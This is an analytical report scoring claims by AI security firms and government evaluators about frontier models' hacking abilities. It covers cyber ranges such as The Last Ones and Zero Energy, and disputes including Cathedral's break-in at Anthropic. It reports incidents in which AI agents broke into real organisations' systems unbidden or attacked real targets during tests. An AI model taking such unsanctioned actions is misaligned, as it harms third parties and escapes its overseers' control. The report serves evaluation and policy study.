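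The table gives scores for nine claims that are specific enough to check. Four of the firms appear here for the first time. XBOW sells an AI agent that attacks customers' systems to find weaknesses, and AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. Safe Security sells tools for managing cyber risk, and Cathedral is a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government.

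| Date | Claim | Evidence offered | What the firm could gain | What happened later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Safe Security and MIT Sloan researchers: AI-enabled groups were behind 81% of ransomware attacks | A count of attacks by group | Sales of security products | MIT Sloan withdrew the paper | Unsupported |
| August 2025 | Irregular: GPT-5 offers attackers only limited help | Scores on 36 private challenges | More testing contracts | XBOW used GPT-5 to find flaws in live systems | Partly too low |
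| August 2025 | XBOW: GPT-5 roughly doubles its agent's performance | Its own benchmark and live targets | Sales of the agent | Other tests also showed strong hacking skills | Probably right, size unchecked |
| Late 2025 | Irregular: models can now do some expert-level hacking tasks | Private tests, public benchmarks, real attacks | Demand for testing | Later models did better still | Accurate |
| Late 2025 | Irregular: models can't yet carry out fully autonomous intrusions | The same report | More testing contracts | Claude broke into real systems in January 2026 | Soon out of date |
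| Late 2025, published July 2026 | Armadin: public hacking benchmarks are useless | Its own agents' results | Sales of continuous testing | Developers retired tests that had become too easy | Mostly right, but told in hindsight |
| April 2026 | Cisco: the models work best with experienced staff and a harness | Its own use | Sales of security products | Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks reported much the same | Accurate for defenders |
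| April 2026 | AISLE: cheap models already have the skills needed to discover flaws | Tests on isolated pieces of code | Sales of its own system | Most of the models also flagged repaired code | Not shown by this test |
| October 2026 | Cathedral: its AI agents found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours | A draft report | Customers and government contracts | Anthropic confirmed the access and disputed its importance | Access confirmed, importance unsettled |

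### Irregular and XBOW on GPT-5

Irregular left the scores out of its own account of GPT-5, but OpenAI published them in the model's system card on August 7, 2025. With a limit of 50 turns per run, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Irregular concluded from the failures on the hard challenges that the model would give "limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker. It also judged that GPT-5 did not enable anyone to find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

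Four challenges are a very small sample. A model that can solve half of all such challenges would still fail all four about 6% of the time.

Eight days later, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) described a much more capable model. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the agent's success rate rose from 55% with a mix of Anthropic and Google models to 79% with GPT-5. XBOW also ran the agent on real companies' systems listed on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite hackers to report flaws. With GPT-5, the agent broke into nearly twice as many of these systems in the same time.

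XBOW credited its platform, which gives the model special tools, runs several agents at once and uses a coordinator to direct them. XBOW sells the platform, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. It had also used the same agent with the older models, so the doubling measures the gain from switching to GPT-5 rather than the platform's contribution.

The two verdicts are partly compatible. De Moor and Ziegler said they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment of the model on its own, and OpenAI had warned that its scores were probably lower bounds. A moderately skilled attacker doesn't have XBOW's platform, so Irregular may have been right about such attackers. Irregular's broader statement about operationally relevant vulnerabilities seems to underestimate the model, since XBOW's agent was already finding flaws in live systems with the previous models. The 50-turn limit probably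 doesn't explain the difference, because XBOW's agent typically needed only 17 iterations to build an exploit.

That November, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) added evidence from hacking competitions. GPT-5 solved two challenges that fewer than 10% of human teams had solved, one in about 20 minutes and the other in 35.

None of this shows that OpenAI should have rated GPT-5 High. The first model it launched under that rating was GPT-5.3-Codex, and it applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

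### The late-2025 shift

Irregular corrected its assessment within months. In a late-2025 report, it described a jump from near zero to roughly 60% on its hard private challenges and called this a genuine change in the threat. It also cited XBOW's agent reaching first place on HackerOne's leaderboard and hackers' use of a frontier model in a real campaign, GTG-1002. Irregular's claim of a shift has held up well, although people still chose the targets in GTG-1002 and checked the model's findings, some of which were made up.

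Irregular also wrote that models still fell short of "fully autonomous intrusions". They could usually produce the right command for the next step, but over thousands of steps they failed to keep to a plan, retain information about a network, or change course when an approach stopped working.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real organisations' systems during one of Irregular's tests, with nobody directing it. The Deep View's *How Anthropic models made easy prey of 3 enterprises* reports that in the three incidents Anthropic disclosed first, the models got in through weak passwords and exposed endpoints. So by the time of Irregular's report, or very soon after it, models could probably break into poorly protected companies without help. The report had covered only publicly available models and warned readers not to treat the limits it described as stable.

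Irregular's claim held up better for larger networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that in June 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 found a zero-day in ComfyUI, a popular AI image-generation tool, but did not fully take over one of the benchmark's simulated networks. The researchers still considered exploration and multi-step planning key bottlenecks. Most agents did substantially better at attacking websites once the researchers told them which addresses were vulnerable, so finding those addresses was a large part of the difficulty.

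Armadin deserves less credit for its judgement on benchmarks. David Slater told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 the company had found public cybersecurity benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". The best models were solving most of Cybench by then, so this was close to true for at least that test. But Slater said it in July 2026, when few people would have disagreed. Irregular published its view at the time and risked being publicly wrong, so its being right is more impressive. "Useless" is also too strong, because a test that a model passes easily still establishes a minimum level of ability.

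### First reactions to Mythos Preview

Most of the launch partners' statements about Mythos Preview were too vague to score. An exception was Cisco representative Grieco's statement to Axios that a company gets the most from these models if it already has experienced security staff and a good harness. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks later described putting a lot of work into their harnesses, which supports his claim. The claim holds for defenders who want reliable findings in their own products, but an attacker who will accept any weak target may need much less expertise and tooling, as the accidental break-ins showed.

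Mozilla's early reaction was accurate too. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, said that Mythos had taken AI well beyond the level of a competent software engineer, and Mozilla's researchers felt "vertigo", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). The 271 fixes in Firefox 150 supported this assessment. But Mozilla makes a browser, so its good record is weak evidence of how well companies that sell security judge AI.

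Sceptics said that Mythos was less special than Anthropic claimed, and the June open letter on Fable called such models "not uniquely good". This was partly right. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its end-to-end attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview was the first, so it was ahead when it appeared, but not for long. Many sceptics, however, had compared Mythos with models far smaller than GPT-5.5.

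### AISLE's test of small models

Within two days of the Mythos announcement, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, had tested whether cheap models could analyse the flaws Anthropic had showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker complete control of a machine. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving the models only the function that contained the flaw, telling them that it handled data from the network, and asking them to assess its security. All eight models found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

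They did worse on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one of the eight recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another called the code "robust". Fort also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw when the attack code was too long to send at once. None proposed Mythos's solution, which was to split it across 15 requests. Some suggested other methods, but Fort didn't run them.

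This design removes the hardest part of the search. Mythos had to find the flawed function among a huge amount of sound code, whereas the small models received it directly, often with hints. A reader in a forum thread started by evelinag (2026) pointed to AISLE's own caveat, which gave "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of a hint. Wraparound, where a number grows too large and starts again from the bottom of its range, is central to the OpenBSD flaw.

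Fort's defence is that a well-designed system would isolate suspicious code before showing it to a model. Mythos had some similar help, because Anthropic's software ranked files by how exposed they were and used a crash detector to check suspected flaws. But a system that scans a whole program will also show the model a great many functions without flaws, and the model has to recognise those as safe.

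Most of the small models couldn't reliably tell flawed code from repaired code. A reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of them still flagged a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six models three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags two-thirds of the others would produce about 6,660 false alarms. The two-thirds rate is probably too pessimistic, since it comes from repaired code, which looks very much like the flawed version. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real flaws.

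GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes on either version of the code. But three correct answers on the repaired code are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%, by the same calculation as for repeated test failures. The model also flagged a harmless snippet from a well-known training exercise that Fort considered trivial.

Fort published the transcripts, added the unfavourable result himself and wrote that the tests did not show open models could find and weaponise the flaw end to end. Others were less careful. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* claimed that AISLE's research "demolishes" the argument that only organisations that can afford a frontier model need to be considered. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* lists several well-known experts and commentators who cited the test, including Bruce Schneier and Gary Marcus. AISLE itself reused the eight-out-of-eight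 result in *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, which argues for the kind of product the company sells.

AISLE has better evidence for the narrower claim that its full system can find real flaws. By April 2026, the system had used a range of models to find more than 180 publicly catalogued flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in one security release. AISLE says its best results came from models other than Anthropic's. When a critic dismissed the April test, Fort replied under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* on the forum LessWrong that the critic was confusing "toy experiments" with AISLE's actual discoveries. AISLE later claimed to match Mythos at finding zero-days, though not at writing exploits.

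Those discoveries show that a good system can find serious flaws without Mythos. But AISLE and Anthropic searched different software with different budgets, so the discoveries can't show whether such a system finds as many flaws as Mythos. A fair comparison would give each model the same complete programs and harness, with no hints, and count both the false alarms and the flaws that maintainers confirm. Anthropic's comparison after the Fable ban had a similar limitation.

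### The ransomware paper

Safe Security's claim made a threat look larger than its evidence could support. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It attributed 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security and the other two for MIT's business school.

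The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks total exactly 2,272. The paper therefore counted every recorded attack by a group it labelled AI-enabled, whether or not AI played any part in the attack. The total depends heavily on these labels. LockBit alone accounted for 815 attacks, so removing it from the list would cut the share from 81% to 52%. Removing RansomHub as well would cut it to 32%.

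Even if all eight labels were right, the figure would show only that most attacks came from groups that had used AI for something. But the authors made a much stronger claim in their summary, that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". In September, with no new evidence, Sivesind told security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that AI had "powered" the attacks.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont attacked the paper that autumn. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as writing that companies that respond to break-ins keep finding familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, specialists couldn't tell how the authors had determined that AI was involved. The paper also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017 that spread automatically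 without AI, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper in November and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The withdrawal doesn't establish the true share, which could range from tiny to substantial depending on what counts as using AI. Safe Security had an obvious interest in the result, but a reader could have found the problem without knowing that, by adding up the table of groups.

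### Cathedral and Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the disbanded cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, had founded Cathedral months earlier. Cathedral was working under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers who look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited third-party software used for tasks such as sales and administration, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

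Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. This is strong evidence for the central claim, because Anthropic would have had good reason to deny it if it were false. Anthropic said the agents had not reached source code, model weights (a model's trained parameters) or customers' conversations with Claude.

The 12-hour figure depends on when Cathedral started timing. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12-hour figure and Anthropic's account can both be true if Cathedral counted only the successful route. The failed attempt also suggests that Anthropic's own software was harder to attack than its suppliers' products.

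Cathedral presented the break-in as a sign that the defences around some of America's most sensitive technology had fallen far behind attackers. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and not disclosed everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Its report was still a draft, and it had not named the software suppliers, so outsiders couldn't check many of these claims.

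The Post asked Alex Stamos, by then head of security at the coding company Cognition, to review the report. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Post's story, Stamos thought that Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though this is difficult for every company. His criticism is more credible because he had organised the letter defending Anthropic's model in June.

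Cathedral could profit from the attention. It had raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies had recently hired it. An unnamed Trump administration official used the case to warn that China might not be far behind "a bunch of kids who have just started a company". The official wasn't neutral either, since the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months.

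The break-in reveals more about Anthropic's office software than about any model the company might release. Details of which model Cathedral used and how much its staff guided the agents would make the break-in more useful as evidence of what AI agents can do.

### What nine claims can support

Nine claims are too few to give any firm a reliability score. Even if a firm made three checkable claims and got all three right, its true accuracy could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

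The sample is also far from random. The ransomware paper became well known partly because it was so bad, and Cathedral's report made the news because its target was famous. A tester's unpublished reports can't appear in such a table. Several of the claims concern the same few models, so one surprising model can make several firms wrong.

Still, the errors have a pattern that fits what is known about testing. The claims that someone had found a flaw or got into a system mostly held up. Irregular's two less successful claims were both about what models couldn't do. One rested on a handful of hard challenges, and newer models soon made the other outdated. The ransomware and AISLE claims instead drew a broad conclusion from a count or test that measured something narrower. Readers should therefore be especially careful with a firm's claims about what models can't do and about how common or important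 something is.

It is harder to say whether contracted testers, access partners and outside commentators differ. Irregular is the only contracted tester in the table, so its record may reflect that one firm more than the role. It published more detail than most others and erred towards understating ability. Limited testing time or a wish to please the developer before a launch could explain the understatement, and these cases don't show which is more likely.

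Most of the partners' statements couldn't be checked, but those that could be scored well. The outside commentators varied most. XBOW and AISLE had used models heavily and published detailed results, while Safe Security's figure depended on labels it didn't explain. All three were selling something, but they differed in whether others could follow their reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

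## What government evaluators do differently

AISI and CAISI test many of the same models as commercial firms, and neither sells security products. But both depend on developers for access to their models, and both answer to politicians. AISI also relies on a commercial security company to help build its hardest tests.

### What AISI and CAISI are

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as part of its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before release.

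AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its annual funding is roughly what Irregular had raised from investors in total, but AISI also has to study persuasion, the control of misaligned models and several other subjects besides hacking.

AISI usually publishes the number of runs and the computing budget along with its results, details missing from Irregular's account of Astra. It also makes its testing software, Inspect, available for free. Because anyone can download an open-weight model, AISI can test those models without asking the developer. It found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Developers deciding whether to withhold a model need an estimate like this because it suggests how long withholding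 would keep the ability from attackers.

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also works with developers by agreement. Meserole told Congress in June that many developers already had voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI. Meserole also asked officials to clarify when information that companies volunteer might become public. For now, outsiders see little of CAISI's work on the newest models. The public learned its view of Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic.

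### The Last Ones, a 32-step attack

In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an AISI staff member explained that the institute invested early in automated tests, starting with capture-the-flag challenges, because it often has only a short time with a model before release. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could solve its expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

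Each challenge tests a narrow skill, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. To measure that, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the test in general terms:

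1. The model starts on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The machine already has access to the company's network.
2. The model surveys the network to find out which machines and services it can reach.
3. It exploits weaknesses in some of them and steals passwords or other credentials.
4. It uses those credentials to move to further machines.
5. It takes apart compiled software to learn how it works, and uses what it learns to gain more access.
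6. It reaches a protected internal database and copies out sensitive data.

These stages contain 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so AISI can see how far an unsuccessful attack got. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. Software summarizes earlier work so the model can continue after its working memory fills up.

A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than any one of them. If a model had a 90% chance of completing each step and couldn't retry, its chance of finishing would be:

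0.9³² ≈ 0.03

To finish 30% of its runs, a model would need to succeed at about 96% of the steps it tried. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can usually try again. But they help explain why models that were already good at single challenges took much longer to complete a whole attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to do it. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's later tests of GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

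| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No complete runs; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs; 22 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 runs | Not completed |

Ten runs per model are too few to show that the newer Mythos was twice as good at The Last Ones. If two equally capable models had nine successes between them in 20 runs, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. The first version of Mythos had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

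Both ranges were easy targets in that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

### Measuring the trend

AISI also estimates how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. It records or estimates how long a human expert takes on each of a set of shorter tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

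In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

Meserole, who represents the developers' industry body, told Congress that the newest models' hacking skills followed a longstanding trend rather than an unexpected jump. Part of the evidence was SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Researchers had forecast a top score of 87% for early 2026. The leading models scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%.

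AISI's evidence is more relevant here, because programming is a different skill from hacking and a benchmark capped at 100% leaves little room to show a jump. But AISI's tasks had also become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI could therefore tell that the models had exceeded its trend but not by how much, and it was unsure whether a new, faster trend had begun.

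### Zero Energy

AISI responded with a harder cyber range. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two models had already solved it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate login systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. The model starts with no passwords. To succeed, it has to recover the scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research network, which gives it control of the Windows machines there. AISI deliberately left no route in, so the model has to find a weakness that the designers didn't know about or didn't think was usable.

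| Model | Complete runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI didn't count a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra because an infrastructure fault ended it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which puts its true success rate on this network above about 78%, at 95% confidence. This result is much more certain than the earlier ones on The Last Ones. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time of the fastest run in its headline, but a typical run took about three times as long.

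The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models behave this way in its ranges before. It saw the result as support for OpenAI's decision to rate the models Critical, because they had carried out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

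Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company in several respects:

- No security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in a simulated network.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in a router's configuration let the models make their connections look as if they came from inside the network.

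The router error matters most because the models could reach the internal machines directly, whereas a real intruder would normally have had to break into an outward-facing machine first. The result is good evidence that the models can take over this kind of network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

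Other differences could have made the test harder than a real attack. The range lacked cloud services, employees to deceive and forgotten old systems, which give attackers more ways in. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thought that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model might improve them.

In September, Irregular had reported that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result doesn't contradict this, because Irregular's hardest challenges were individual products with strong protections, while Zero Energy was a whole network in which one badly chosen setting could be enough for an attack to succeed. A reader who saw only the phrase "hardened target" in both reports could easily think one of the testers had made a mistake.

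### Voluntary tests in the United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. Axios reported that federal agencies had until August 1 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the models' abilities. It also reported that leading developers were objecting to the largely improvised testing then in use. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished a voluntary framework by the deadline and had begun discussing what to do next.

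The framework covers tests of a model's offensive cyber capability before general release. Participation is voluntary, so the government can't use the framework to demand access to a model, let alone a version with the safeguards switched off. The framework also doesn't require developers to hold back a model that does alarmingly well. Because the benchmarking is classified, outsiders are unlikely to see the tasks or the scores.

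The government can stop a release by other means. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government when the department lifted the controls. Around the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations, all approved by the White House. The list was secret and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it didn't think this should become the norm.

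In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official replied that the White House didn't approve private companies' releases. Both could be literally true, since choosing a model's first users isn't formally the same as approving its release, but the distinction won't matter much to a developer that can launch only to 20 approved customers.

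US officials can therefore restrict a release without publishing a test, while the tests themselves can't block one. If the government limits a model, the public may not be able to tell whether it acted because of a measured danger, a dispute with the developer or a wish to keep the model for its own use.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed stronger government powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

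- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

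Evaluators inside a company could follow a model through training, so they wouldn't have to fit all their work into the days before launch. They might also see internal records that outside testers lack. The main risk is that evaluators who work every day with a developer's staff may come to share the staff's assumptions, as can happen with inspectors in other industries.

Tests would also have to meet a higher standard if their results could be used to block releases. AISI can publish the Zero Energy result with a note about the router and let readers take that into account. If a regulator had blocked a model because of the same result, the developer could reasonably have challenged the decision on the grounds that the test gave the model a head start.

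### How governments compare with commercial firms

| | Government evaluators | Commercial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement, which politicians can disrupt | By contract or partnership, on the developer's terms |
| Knowledge of attackers | Intelligence and national incident reports | Break-ins at customers, for firms that handle them |
| Sales | No security products to sell | Often sell defences, testing or both |
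| Speed | Harder ranges can take months to build | Can often publish on launch day |
| Pay | Lower | Higher |
| Secrecy | AISI publishes detailed results; US benchmarking is classified | Private challenges and mostly undisclosed contracts |
| Outside pressure | Ministers, allies and developers | Developers, customers and investors |

Governments' clearest advantage is probably their knowledge of attackers. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organisations deal with attacks and is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's security design. CrowdStrike and Mandiant also see many real break-ins, though firms that only test models do not. No company can routinely draw on secret intelligence about what foreign governments are planning.

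Speed is a weakness of government evaluators. According to Thesis9, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and models beat it the first time AISI used it. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, models can handle tasks about twice as long by the time such a range is ready. Publication can be slow too. AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and two weeks after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The results came too late to help the public judge either launch, although AISI can give a developer its findings privately beforehand.

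Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government even though it pays less than private employers. Many of them came from the developers whose models they now test. AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Having worked for a developer helps staff understand the models, but it may also make them more sympathetic to their former employers.

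### Are governments neutral?

Governments don't sell firewalls, but they have other interests in what a test finds.

GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) defend their countries' systems and break into other people's. A model that finds zero-days helps with both. Britain and the United States each have a formal procedure for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for government operations. If a classified test reveals a new flaw in a popular product, officials will face that choice, and the product's users may never hear about it. An agency that wants a powerful model for its own work might also prefer other people to have less access. The NSA reportedly favoured export controls before Fable's release, although fear of foreign attackers would explain that position just as well.

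Early access is valuable to governments for defence too. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This aim is reasonable, but the request limited an ally's ability to check a danger both countries faced.

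The White House reversed the request after 17 days, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). AISI's access had already looked uncertain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month.

Developers can refuse to share their models with AISI, so it may lose access to a developer's next model if it publishes a harsh report, much as a commercial firm may lose its next contract. The British government also wants developers' help with more than testing. When DSIT, AISI's parent department, renamed the institute, its press release quoted Anthropic's chief executive. Most of the quotation was about how Claude might improve British public services, and in the rest he promised to keep working with AISI.

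AISI is also close to political decisions. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, has also been security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce since September, according to Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on October 12, lists AISI as one of its four publishers. In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control. The announcement also promised that the government, which evaluates frontier models through AISI, would use them more widely to find flaws in its own systems, after two pilots had helped to identify and fix more than a thousand.

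None of this shows that AISI has changed a result. It has been unusually open about its own mistakes, including the router error and the July incident in which its test agents attacked real targets. Its reports are detailed enough for readers to see where a conclusion is weak. The Zero Energy result is a weak test of its independence, though, because OpenAI had already rated both models Critical. AISI would demonstrate its independence more clearly if it found a serious danger that a developer had denied and published that finding before launch.

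CAISI is in a harder position because it belongs to the department that imposed the Fable ban. Its staff may be entirely impartial, but outsiders have little way to tell because they have no CAISI report to compare with that decision.

### Where governments rely on commercial firms

Government and commercial results are not always independent of each other. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps also quotes AISI thanking it for "designing and building" the ranges used in AISI's earlier research on multi-step attacks. The company sells similar ranges to AI developers and advertises them as neutral.

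SpecterOps has useful experience for this work because its staff carry out authorised attacks on real companies and base their scenarios on what succeeded. But if a developer used SpecterOps' commercial ranges while improving a model, the model might learn how SpecterOps designs networks and do better on AISI's ranges than on a real network. There is no evidence that this has happened. AISI could reduce the risk by having different companies build different ranges and by disclosing which developers also buy from them.

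AISI has also commissioned custom capture-the-flag challenges, and Irregular works with the British government as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic. Two reports on the same model may therefore draw on the same small group of specialists. Two reports are still better than one, particularly when the testers use different targets, as Irregular and AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. But agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected testers.

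Britain may also gain a commercial interest in testing. The government estimated in 2025 that, with the right support, the country's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers and help set the requirements for government contracts. AISI would be well qualified to do this, but it would then be promoting some of the firms whose findings it might need to contradict.

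## Choosing who tests, who pays and who publishes

A developer can prevent many of the problems with outside tests by settling the terms before testing starts. It should first decide what question it wants answered. If it starts by hiring a well-known firm, it will probably get an answer to whatever question that firm is good at answering.

### Matching the evaluator to the question

| What the developer needs to know | Suitable evaluator | What the evaluator needs |
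|---|---|---|
| How well the model hacks | A security firm or AISI, with private challenges and realistic cyber ranges | The model without its safeguards, a large budget and enough time |
| Whether the safeguards hold | Specialists in jailbreaks | The version and settings that customers will get, and some view of how the safeguards react |
| What the model would add to the abilities of hostile states | A government body with access to intelligence | Early access, and staff with security clearance |
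| Whether the developer's whole argument about risk is sound | A reviewer such as METR | Internal evidence, staff to question and freedom to disagree |

One firm may be able to do two of these jobs, but it shouldn't check its own work. If a firm supplies the test network, for example, someone else should confirm that the network is closed.

### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

When METR reviews a developer's argument about risk, it checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly covers misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic supported its argument with eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

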